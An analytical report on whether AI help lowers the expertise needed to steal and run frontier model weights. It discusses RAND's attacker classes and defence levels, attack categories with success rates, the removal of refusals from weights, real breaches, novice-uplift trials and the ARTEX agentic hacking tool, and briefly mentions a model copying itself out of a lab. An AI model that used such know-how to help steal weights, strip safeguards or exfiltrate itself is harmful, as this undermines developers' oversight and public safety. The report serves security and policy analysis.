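# Whether AI Assistance Lowers the Expertise Barrier to Stealing and Hosting Model Weights

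## What are model weights, and why would anyone steal them?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned during training. They are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines without the permission or even the knowledge of the company that built it. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, therefore try to keep the file to themselves. Stealing the weights and then running the model both take rare skill, but AI systems can now do part of that skilled work, including for attackers. How far this lowers the barrier depends on how much of it is expertise, which an AI assistant might supply, and how much is access, money and hardware, which advice alone does not provide.

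### How training makes the weights

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections from each layer to the next. A weight is the strength of one connection (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). To run the model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights of the first layer, adds up the results and passes these to the next layer. The last layer produces a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The computer picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, building the answer one token at a time. The program that does the arithmetic is fairly short and differs little between models. All of a model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, French or computer networks is stored in its weights.

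The weights start out as random numbers. The developer has the network predict the next token in a piece of text, and an algorithm then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. According to Bengio and colleagues, this first round, called pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second round, post-training, adjusts the same weights further with less, more carefully selected material so that the model follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The refusals are therefore also stored largely in the weights, and someone who has the file can alter them.

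Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. A 2024 report by RAND, a non-profit research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also cites an estimate that running a trained model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, GPT-4's training cost would pay for processing more than 15 trillion tokens.

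Besides the file, RAND says a thief would need the model's architecture, the plan of layers and connections that determines where each number goes, and computing power to run the model. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and thinks a thief might infer it from how the weights are laid out. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, added some knowledge of machine learning to the list in Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He called all of these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights from scratch, but they might be much bigger obstacles for an unskilled thief.

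### How big the file is

A parameter is any number that the model learns, and in common usage, as in RAND's, "weights" covers all of them. The size of the file follows from how many there are and how finely the computer records each one:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

This report uses a model with one trillion parameters as its running example. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the file is a trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). Engineers can shrink it by quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits but reduces the model's quality somewhat. At 4 bits per parameter, the file is 0.5 TB.

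A trillion parameters is a realistic size for a model and no longer an especially large one. The research group Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2025, at about that size. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the investor Tunguz, and would take up 2.8 TB at 8 bits per parameter or 1.4 TB at 4 bits. RAND considers the size of such files an advantage for defenders, because a transfer that large is easier to detect or block than the theft of an architecture, which an engineer can memorise.

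### Open and closed weights

Anyone can download Kimi K3 because Moonshot published its weights. Developers of such open-weight models permanently give up control of them, because nobody can recall the copies once they are in circulation. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models closed. Customers send requests to the company's servers and receive answers without receiving the weights.

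A company that keeps its model's weights closed can watch what its customers do with the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic recently banned accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could notice the misuse because the requests passed through its own systems. If those users had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, no company could have seen it.

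Only closed weights are worth stealing, but open-weight models show what people do with a model once they have the file. They are also the free alternative that a thief has to compare with a stolen model.

### Three acts under one name

News reports use "stealing a model" for three different things. One is weight theft, in which an intruder or a disloyal employee copies the weight file itself and can then keep the whole model indefinitely.

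Someone can also copy a model's abilities through its public interface, by sending it many requests and training a different model on the answers. This is called distillation. No file leaves the company, and the copier ends up with new weights that reproduce some of the original's abilities. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) refers to something like this when it attributes much of China's apparent progress in AI to capabilities "extracted" from American models.

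Attackers can also use someone else's account, keys or server without permission, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Symantec who refer to a "stolen model" in one such case. The attackers were sending their requests to somebody else's machine, and the weights had not moved. The machine's owner would have paid for the computing.

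Headlines rarely distinguish between these three acts. A TechRadar headline that begins *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* also mentions a White House accusation that China was "stealing from Anthropic", which could describe any of them. The distinction matters here because the acts require different skills, so a rise in hijacked accounts is no evidence that weight theft has become easier. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025, although RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model.

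Weight theft itself breaks down into five stages:

1. Get in: gain a foothold in the company's network, or the help of someone who already has one.
2. Reach the weights: move from that foothold to the systems that hold the file, and past whatever protects it there.
3. Get them out: transfer the file to a place that the thief controls.
4. Run them: find enough hardware and make the model answer requests on it.
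5. Adapt them: train the model further, for instance to remove its refusals.

Nevo likewise treats entry, movement through the network and the defences around the weights as separate obstacles, with the need to stay unnoticed on top of them. The fifth stage is optional. A thief who wants to use the model has to succeed at all of the first four, so the overall chance is a product:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

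where each p is the chance of passing that stage after passing the ones before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief has a 50% chance at every stage except getting the file out, where the chance is 2%. Overall that makes 0.25%. An AI assistant that made entry certain would double this, to 0.5%, and the theft would still almost always fail. Strong help at one stage can therefore coexist with very little change in the outcome, and the stages need separate evidence.

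### What the thief gains

The most obvious reason to steal a model's weights is to use the model without supervision. As Nevo points out, monitoring on the developer's servers doesn't cover a model that runs elsewhere. Further training can also undo the refusals added in post-training, and people routinely do this to open-weight models. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals someone has removed. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. A stolen model would have the same weakness, and Bengio and colleagues note that whoever held it would lack a legitimate developer's legal and commercial reasons for caution.

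*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short essay that Dave Banerjee says he wrote hastily, lists the reasons an attacker might have. Banerjee doubts that anyone could make a business of selling access to a stolen model, because even a state such as Russia lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices, and the victim could respond by releasing a better model. He thinks other governments might pay $100 million or more for the weights, though he is not sure the weights would be worth that much to them. Activists might publish the weights out of principle. He also mentions that a model could copy itself out of the laboratory, in which case a human thief's skill would hardly matter.

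Banerjee thinks weights reveal little of a developer's trade secrets beyond the model's architecture. RAND's later study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), partly supports him. It treats the techniques and know-how behind a model as a separate asset from its weights, spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories, but notes that the weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them. Those techniques are valuable. The study reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who steals only the weights gets a finished model but rather little of the ability to build its successor.

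### Why steal what is nearly free?

Banerjee doubts the value of stolen weights mainly because open-weight models are free. If these models trail the frontier by only a couple of months, a thief goes to great effort for only a couple of months' advantage.

Epoch AI has tried to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and on that index the best open-weight models since January 2026 have been four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones on average. Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points, so the gap had not closed. Bengio and colleagues write of a lag of up to a year, but they were working from older data. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months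 earlier in November 2025, scored 153.5.

A lag of four months is roughly what Banerjee's argument requires, and practitioners' impressions are consistent with it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. But the average may somewhat understate the lag. Epoch AI compares a difference of 8 points to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The lag also varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6–7 months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026. Stealing the weights of a model already on sale would therefore give the thief a lead over open-weight models of between a few months and most of a year, provided that developers keep publishing such models at the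 present rate.

Banerjee makes an exception for models that the developer has not released. Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the closed models it can test, but a laboratory may be using something stronger in-house. He gives the example of a future GPT-8 that OpenAI uses internally to speed up AI research fivefold. A rival government that stole it could get the same speedup. If nothing comparable became available for four months, the thief could do twenty months' worth of research at the old pace in that time. This is a best case for the thief, since the fivefold gain presumably depends on having OpenAI's chips to run the model and its experiments. Even a fraction of that gain, though, would be worth more than early access to a chatbot.

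Events late in 2026 suggest another reason to want the newest models. According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, US officials disclosed that the two companies had developed software able to break some encryption standards. The National Security Agency spoke of a "significant threat" to encryption, but Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the agency and other officials jointly said the risk was not immediate and widespread. A four-month lag would be long for an intelligence service that could spend it reading its rivals' traffic before they changed their encryption.

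For Nevo, how long a stolen model stays useful depends on the thief's purpose. When countries compete to have the best models, he grants that a stolen one loses value as newer ones appear, though it might still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. He worries more about someone who wants to do "something terrible" with it. A model that is good enough for that will still be good enough after the company releases newer ones.

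This is right about newer closed models, but it does not quite answer Banerjee's point about free substitutes. A patient terrorist could wait for an open-weight model with the same ability and download it. Nevo could reply, with some support, that the ability may not arrive on schedule. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which according to Bengio and colleagues can make a model ten times as resistant to later harmful training as defences added afterwards. An open-weight model might then match a closed one on Epoch AI's index but lack the skill the attacker wants. It is unclear how many developers of open-weight models will filter their training data this way.

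These considerations make governments the most likely thieves. They have the most use for an unreleased model, and some have the hardware to exploit it. Banerjee suggests that they may get only one attempt, because the victim would tighten its security afterwards. That is a reason to save the attempt for a model worth having. But the governments best placed to try already employ skilled hackers, so they least need an AI assistant's expertise. Amateurs and small groups would gain most from its help, but for most of their purposes a model they can download for free is nearly as good. Banerjee considers a world in which attackers have such an advantage over defenders that many low-skilled groups could steal a model from a leading laboratory. He thinks it very unlikely, and says he would worry more about states even then.

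## How much skill does stealing weights take without AI?

Amateurs and small groups have the most to gain from an AI assistant's expertise, so it matters how much of the difficulty of stealing weights comes from lacking expertise. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) estimates something close to this. It lists 38 methods of attack and rates how likely five classes of attacker are to succeed with each.

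The ratings can serve as a baseline for theft without AI because they date from mid-2024, before AI agents (models that use tools to carry out a series of actions) were much help to hackers. That has since changed, as Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

RAND's published ratings are a rough consensus of expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The experts gave estimates, criticised the drafts and discussed them in workshops, but most commented on only a minority of the methods. They disagreed less about amateurs and criminals than about states, which helps here because states already have the skills that an AI assistant would offer.

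### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines each by the people, time, money and infrastructure behind an operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
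| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4: standard state operations | 100 people from various professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

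Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adapted this framework to the theft of research know-how, for which they list 44 methods.

Attackers in higher classes have more skill, but they also have more of other resources. An OC2 attacker is more capable than an OC1 attacker and also has weeks instead of days and ten times the money. If an OC2 attacker succeeds where an OC1 attacker fails, we cannot tell from the ratings alone whether skill, time or money made the difference. An AI assistant could supply expertise, and an agent that works around the clock might reduce the staff and time needed, but neither could supply legal cover or a tap on the telephone network.

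The classes describe what an operation is capable of, whoever runs it. An amateur whose AI tools let them match ten professionals who have a million dollars would count as OC3. The scale is therefore useful for expressing uplift (the gain in someone's chance of success from AI help), though the amateur would have to make up for much besides skill.

An employee who already has access to the weights needs less skill to steal them, because they don't have to break in. RAND puts a disgruntled employee in the same class as a syndicate of ten professionals. The employee has far less money and expertise, but RAND groups the two because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

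Skill is hardly scarce for states. RAND notes that then-FBI director Christopher Wray implied in 2023 that China employed more than 175,000 hackers. It also estimates that the leading cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year. These states keep tools and footholds ready for reuse, so another operation takes far fewer resources than it would for a newcomer who had to develop everything first.

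### Five levels of protection

Each class of attacker has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, which describes the protection that would probably stop those attackers. RAND assigns a defensive measure to the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the method the measure guards against.

SL1 means using modern commercial products properly, with multi-factor login, fairly regular updates and a log of who accessed what. RAND considers this enough to stop only the most trivial attackers. At SL2, the developer keeps the weights only on servers, encrypts them, guards its data centres and has outsiders test its defences. SL2 still depends on employees being honest, although insiders are among the biggest risks to a company at that level.

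SL3 drops that assumption. Fewer people can use the weights, they work through software that makes copying harder, and the most sensitive actions can require more than one person's approval. Some of the experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people who can use them fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

At SL4, the developer enforces its most important restrictions in hardware rather than software. SL5 keeps stored weights on a completely isolated network, and nobody may approach them unsupervised. In 2024 RAND said that no company could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a design for a purpose-built SL5 facility.

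The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and in principle a thief has to get through all of them. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### What each attacker can do

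A rating of 1 means a single operation using the method has up to a 20% chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a rating of 5 means more than 80%. The table below shows how many methods in each of RAND's nine categories give an attacker a better than 20% chance.

| Category | Methods | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws to run unauthorised code | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
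| Misusing existing passwords, keys and permissions | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Breaking the access control system itself | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Attacks specific to AI systems | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reaching isolated networks, or eavesdropping | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Physical access to buildings and equipment | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
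| Going through suppliers | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bribing, pressuring or planting people | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| All | 38 | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |

Amateurs have a better than 20% chance of success with ten methods, and about even odds with three of them: deceiving employees, using passwords or keys the victim has left exposed, and attacking software the victim hasn't updated. Nine methods, including planting a job candidate and an armed break-in, are out of reach for everyone below OC4 (RAND's text gives eight, but its table lists nine).

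The largest step is from OC2 to OC3, which makes 14 more methods feasible. About half of these depend little on programming skill, such as bribery, extortion, getting physical access to equipment and listening in on communications. An AI assistant that turned a lone professional into an excellent programmer would probably make only some of the 14 feasible.

The ratings estimate the chance that an attack on an average technology company at SL1 brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more obstacles remain. They are not the chances of stealing a frontier model. An amateur's even odds of deceiving an employee, for example, are the odds of a useful first step at an ordinary firm. The ratings describe the most capable attackers in each class, and they combine three things: whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the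 cost and risk.

However, RAND thinks its ratings may be too low overall, because attackers presumably have methods that the experts had never heard of. RAND also marked seven of the 38 methods as liable to change very quickly: deceiving employees, guessing passwords and all five AI-specific attacks, including distillation.

### Skill, access, money and patience

RAND doesn't split its ratings into skill and other obstacles, but individual methods give a fair idea of how such a split would look.

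Finding a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, is the best example of a skill barrier. An amateur has at most a 20% chance of finding one, a capable professional 20–40% and a syndicate 60–80%. These differences should shrink if AI systems can find zero-days for people who couldn't find them alone. But attackers with enough money can already buy zero-days instead of finding them. RAND gives $500,000 as an illustrative cost of buying or developing a serious flaw in the Chrome browser, which is half of a syndicate's whole budget and fifty times the professional's. Cheap AI help would therefore replace a lot of money as well as skill.

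Amateurs and professionals have the same chance, 40–60%, of stealing weights through exposed passwords and keys. Logging in with a valid key is easy for both, but the victim must have exposed one, and the attacker's expertise can't guarantee that. AI might help someone search for exposed keys more thoroughly, though better technique probably adds little here.

Planted devices show what can happen once someone has removed the skill barrier. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. The manufacturer has done the difficult engineering, and an amateur can afford the cable. Yet an amateur's chance of success with planted devices is still only 20–40%, against 60–80% for a syndicate, probably because someone has to get the device into the right building and connect it to the right machine. AI advice may similarly make expertise easier to obtain without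 getting anyone into the building.

Bribery depends on money and contacts. Its chance of success rises from at most 20% for an OC2 attacker to 60–80% for an OC3 attacker, whose budget is a hundred times larger. An AI assistant could draft the offer to an employee, but the attacker would still have to find the money and someone willing to take it, and risk the employee reporting it.

Getting an accomplice hired by the developer mainly requires patience. Even syndicates have at most a 20% chance of succeeding, compared with 40–60% for a standard state operation and more than 80% for a top-priority one. A state can wait years for its candidate to be hired and gain access to the weights. AI might help the candidate prepare for interviews, but it would not make the employer recruit faster.

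For an outsider with little money, expertise is a significant part of the barrier to stealing weights. It is probably the largest part for purely digital attacks, and a smaller part for attacks that rely on people or physical access to buildings. This difference would matter less if digital attacks were enough on their own. Whether they are depends on how well the victim has protected the weights, and the security of an average technology company is a poor guide to that.

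### How the stages combine

A theft succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. A thief who also wants to adapt the model must complete five stages.

The following numbers are invented, and only illustrate how help at some stages affects the total.

| | Chance at each of four stages | Chance at the remaining stage | Chance of the whole theft |
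|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| AI help with four stages | 90% | 50% | 33% |
| No help, one very hard stage | 50% | 1% | 0.06% |
| AI help with four stages, one very hard stage | 90% | 1% | 0.66% |

In both pairs, AI help makes the thief about ten times as likely to succeed, since (0.9 ÷ 0.5)⁴ is 10.5. Theft becomes a serious danger in the first pair but remains unlikely in the second. Saying that AI makes theft "ten times easier" would be true of both, so we also need to know how likely the thief was to succeed without AI.

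Methods within a stage combine differently, because the thief needs only one of them to work. Suppose there are three independent ways in, each with a 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If AI raises one of the three to 90%, the chance of getting in rises only to 97.5%. So when a company already has several weaknesses, an attacker who gets better at exploiting one of them is not much more likely to succeed. AI assistance matters far more at a stage where no method worked before.

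The chances of getting through each layer of defence multiply, as they do across stages. If a thief has a 50% chance at each of SL5's eight independent layers, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.4%. If AI raised the chance at every layer to 90%, that would rise to 43%. Defences with many layers therefore lose the most, in relative terms, when the same kind of help works against every layer. They hold up better if the layers demand different things of the attacker, since better hacking doesn't help a thief get past a guard or into a locked cabinet. RAND also recommends varied defences, because strong protection against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

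#### Many attempts

A 0.66% chance looks small, but more than one person might try. If a hundred attackers each have that chance and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0066)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 48%

Without AI help, about 6 of the same hundred attempts would succeed. An assistant that anyone can use may also lead more people to try, which would further raise the number of successes.

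The assumption that attempts are independent is questionable, though. A defender who notices a failed attempt can close the gap the attacker used, replace the stolen passwords and watch more closely. If each failure halved the next attacker's chance, the chance that any attempt succeeded would be only about 1.3%, even with unlimited attempts. But the defender has to notice the failures, and RAND reports that most advanced persistent threats (sophisticated, long-running intrusions) go undiscovered for years. Attackers can also learn from failed attempts.

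The attempts may also all face the same obstacle. Suppose the 1% at the hardest stage means that one company in a hundred has a flaw there. A company without the flaw would withstand all hundred attackers, so their combined chance against a given company could not exceed 1%. If the 1% instead reflects luck that varies between attempts, such as whether an employee is careless that day, repetition helps much more. Real defences presumably involve some of both. Attempts on different companies would be closer to independent, but fewer than a hundred companies have frontier models to steal.

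### What has leaked so far

The known cases mostly involve people who already had access. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second. The first was LLaMA, which Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, copies were circulating freely online. Whoever first shared the file probably had permission to download it. The arguable case is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024 and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required a break-in, so these cases provide little evidence about how hard one would be.

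Insiders have also taken valuable material other than weights. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. They accused him of copying more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year while he worked there. If the accusation is right, he used access from his job that an outsider would have needed considerable skill to get.

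Bengio and colleagues found that no weight theft had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, which is only weak evidence that none had happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that copied a model would have strong reason to keep it secret, so the theft would be harder to notice than a leak to the whole internet.

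Two breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, come closer to a theft of weights by outsiders. The company discovered the first on 6 October. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), someone had used internal Fireworks credentials to get into a number of customers' accounts. In the second, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026), attackers compromised a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, then reached the company's own development systems.

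It is less clear what model data they took. The company's bulletin, quoted in Claims Journal, says the data affected in the first breach included "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. "Incomplete models" could mean models still in training or files with parts missing. The Russian business publication Инк reports that Fireworks also named model weights among the data compromised in the second breach. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also mentions weights.

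None of these accounts identifies whose weights they were. Fireworks mainly gives developers access to open-weight models, so they were most likely customised versions of such models. If so, a thief would have gained only the customer's changes, since the originals were free to download. Nothing in the reports suggests that a frontier developer's closed weights were involved. The reports also do not mention the attackers using AI, although victims often cannot tell whether attackers used it.

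The attackers seem to have relied heavily on access already given to others. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) relays Uber's account that an intruder used the vendor's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data, and that Uber's alerts never went off. The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to some stored data. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, an attacker used that key, found further credentials in the data, and eventually placed a tampered program in Cursor's online store. The attacker needed technical skill to tamper with the program, but got initial access with a valid key.

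Fireworks attributes the first breach to a well-known criminal group that was after money, which would make the breach roughly an OC3 operation. It also links its breaches to the wave of LLMjacking that Google's security researchers described in November. According to Greig, some LLMjacking groups only break in, then hand over to others who resell the access. So a buyer can skip the stage that takes the most hacking skill, with or without an AI assistant. If the Fireworks attackers wanted computing time and credentials, they may have taken the weights only because they were there.

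## Does AI help unskilled people break into computer systems?

Investigators of a break-in can sometimes tell that the intruder used AI, but they can't see how the same intruder would have done without it. To measure how much AI improves performance, known as uplift, researchers have to give the same task to people with AI and to similar people without it.

### How researchers measure uplift

The most reliable method is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers assign volunteers by lot either to a group that can use AI or to a control group that can't. With enough volunteers, the two groups will have much the same skill and motivation, so a difference in their results probably comes from the AI:

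uplift = share who succeed with AI − share who succeed without AI

The result depends heavily on what the control group may use. People without AI can still read tutorials and download attack tools, and a control group denied these would make AI look more useful than it is. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI in chemistry and biology, researchers often give the control group basic internet access. But AI now writes some online content, and search engines increasingly have AI built in. Participants may also use a commercial chatbot after hours or compare notes with someone in the other group. Any of this gives the control group some AI help and makes the measured uplift too small. Incentives can also change performance dramatically. A volunteer may give up on a hard task sooner than a criminal who expects to profit from it.

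### Trials with the chatbots of 2025

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, commissioned the main trial on hacking from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which were among the best models of the time. Participants had eight hours to work through three chains of hacking challenges, each representing an attack from beginning to end.

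AI made little measurable difference to whether people finished a chain. The estimated effects were generally statistically insignificant, so chance could plausibly explain them, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for participants with a technical background.

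An uplift of 18 points sounds large, but a trial of this size can't reliably distinguish it from luck. Suppose half the participants were novices, so that about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, and that 48% and 30% of them finished. Only the 18-point difference comes from the study; the other numbers are invented. The margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level would be

1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 39 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.21

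or 21 points, so the true uplift could be anything from slightly below zero to 39 points. Researchers would need about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this big. The trial is therefore weak evidence that chatbots helped novices, and hardly any evidence that they didn't.

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, without making them better at every task. Help that fades after the first steps would only slightly change a thief's overall chance of success.

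Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, although these differences were also not statistically significant. The comparison may understate AI's effect because it excludes everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower people finish when they would otherwise have given up, including them would have lowered the AI group's average speed.

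A smaller experiment found a clearer benefit. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, studied "script kiddies", low-skilled attackers who rely on other people's code. In the experiment, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, some using code from mid-2025 AI models and others using only the internet. On average, participants got 0.88 steps further with the AI models' code than with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

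When Che and colleagues analysed the results task by task, the effect was no longer statistically significant, which they attributed to having only eight tasks. They estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen participant with AI code would do better than one without it, but the confidence interval ran from 46% to 72%, a range that includes 50%, which would mean no difference.

Weaker participants seem to have gained most. On average, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people who do badly on one task partly through bad luck tend to do better on the next, with or without help. Still, both experiments suggest that chatbots gave modest help in 2025, and more to people with less skill.

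Results from a hacking competition suggest that AI hinders unskilled hackers. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't, over three days and 36 challenges. Experienced teams did considerably better with agents, while less skilled teams did worse. The comparison wasn't randomized, so the beginners who used agents may simply have been weaker than those who didn't. But the agents could also have hurt their performance, since people who don't understand an agent's work can't tell when it has gone wrong.

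Case studies are less useful here because even one that follows a beginner closely can't show how far the same person would have got with a good textbook. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) concludes from a case study that an agent framework gave a novice structure and guidance and reduced the mental effort of getting started. That is plausible and agrees with RAND's finding about onboarding.

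### When an agent does the work

In both experiments, people had to carry out most of the attack themselves. An AI agent takes over much of that work, which may help unskilled people more than better advice would.

In April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from RAND's trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they intervened only when a process had frozen. They concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now do what most earlier participants had failed to do in eight hours. They also thought it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices could exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if not already.

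This is a big change in well under a year, but it doesn't measure uplift. No novices took part, and the researchers presumably knew what a successful attack looked like. Both the models and the tools around them had improved, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from using an agent instead of a chatbot. In at least one case, a model also used progress that a different model had already made on the same target.

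The challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player looks for hidden data on a deliberately vulnerable machine. They were easier than a real attack in that a solution always exists and nobody tries to stop the player. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders, who may also have help from AI.

In 2025 the harder challenges were too difficult for almost everyone, and by April 2026 they were easy for an agent. We can't tell from either result how much a novice's own skill still matters. In a good trial, novices with agents and a control group with older attack tools that anyone can download would both try to get into a defended network, but nobody appears to have published one.

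### What ARTEX shows about novices

Without such a trial, the best evidence comes from real attacks, and much of it concerns a platform called ARTEX. A developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX on 26 July 2026 as a free tool for authorised security testing, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The operator connects it to a separate AI model and sets a goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents then plans and carries out the attack. Criminals and state-linked groups began using ARTEX within weeks of its release.

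On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that, according to the FBI, the platform lets attackers "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. The FBI said some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access, roughly the powers of an administrator, in under three hours. It also cited a count of more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles that anyone could reach over the internet.

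These claims rest on different evidence, and only the first is about novices, so together they don't show that well over a thousand novices can take over a company's network in an afternoon.

The three-hour figure comes from Microsoft, according to Kiến Thức's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc dùng AI tự động hóa tấn công*. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Microsoft was describing Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The figure is for the fastest cases, not the average, according to International Business Times Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks*. It shows how fast capable attackers can be with ARTEX.

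It is hard to tell from the number of consoles who operates them. The security company Check Point found 1,608 live consoles. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, found 1,465, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. About 650 of these sat in two blocks of identically configured machines, leaving about 815 that looked distinct. A Censys researcher says in UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online* that some consoles belong to legitimate testers. But scans also miss any console behind a firewall, so the number of attackers could be well above or below 1,600.

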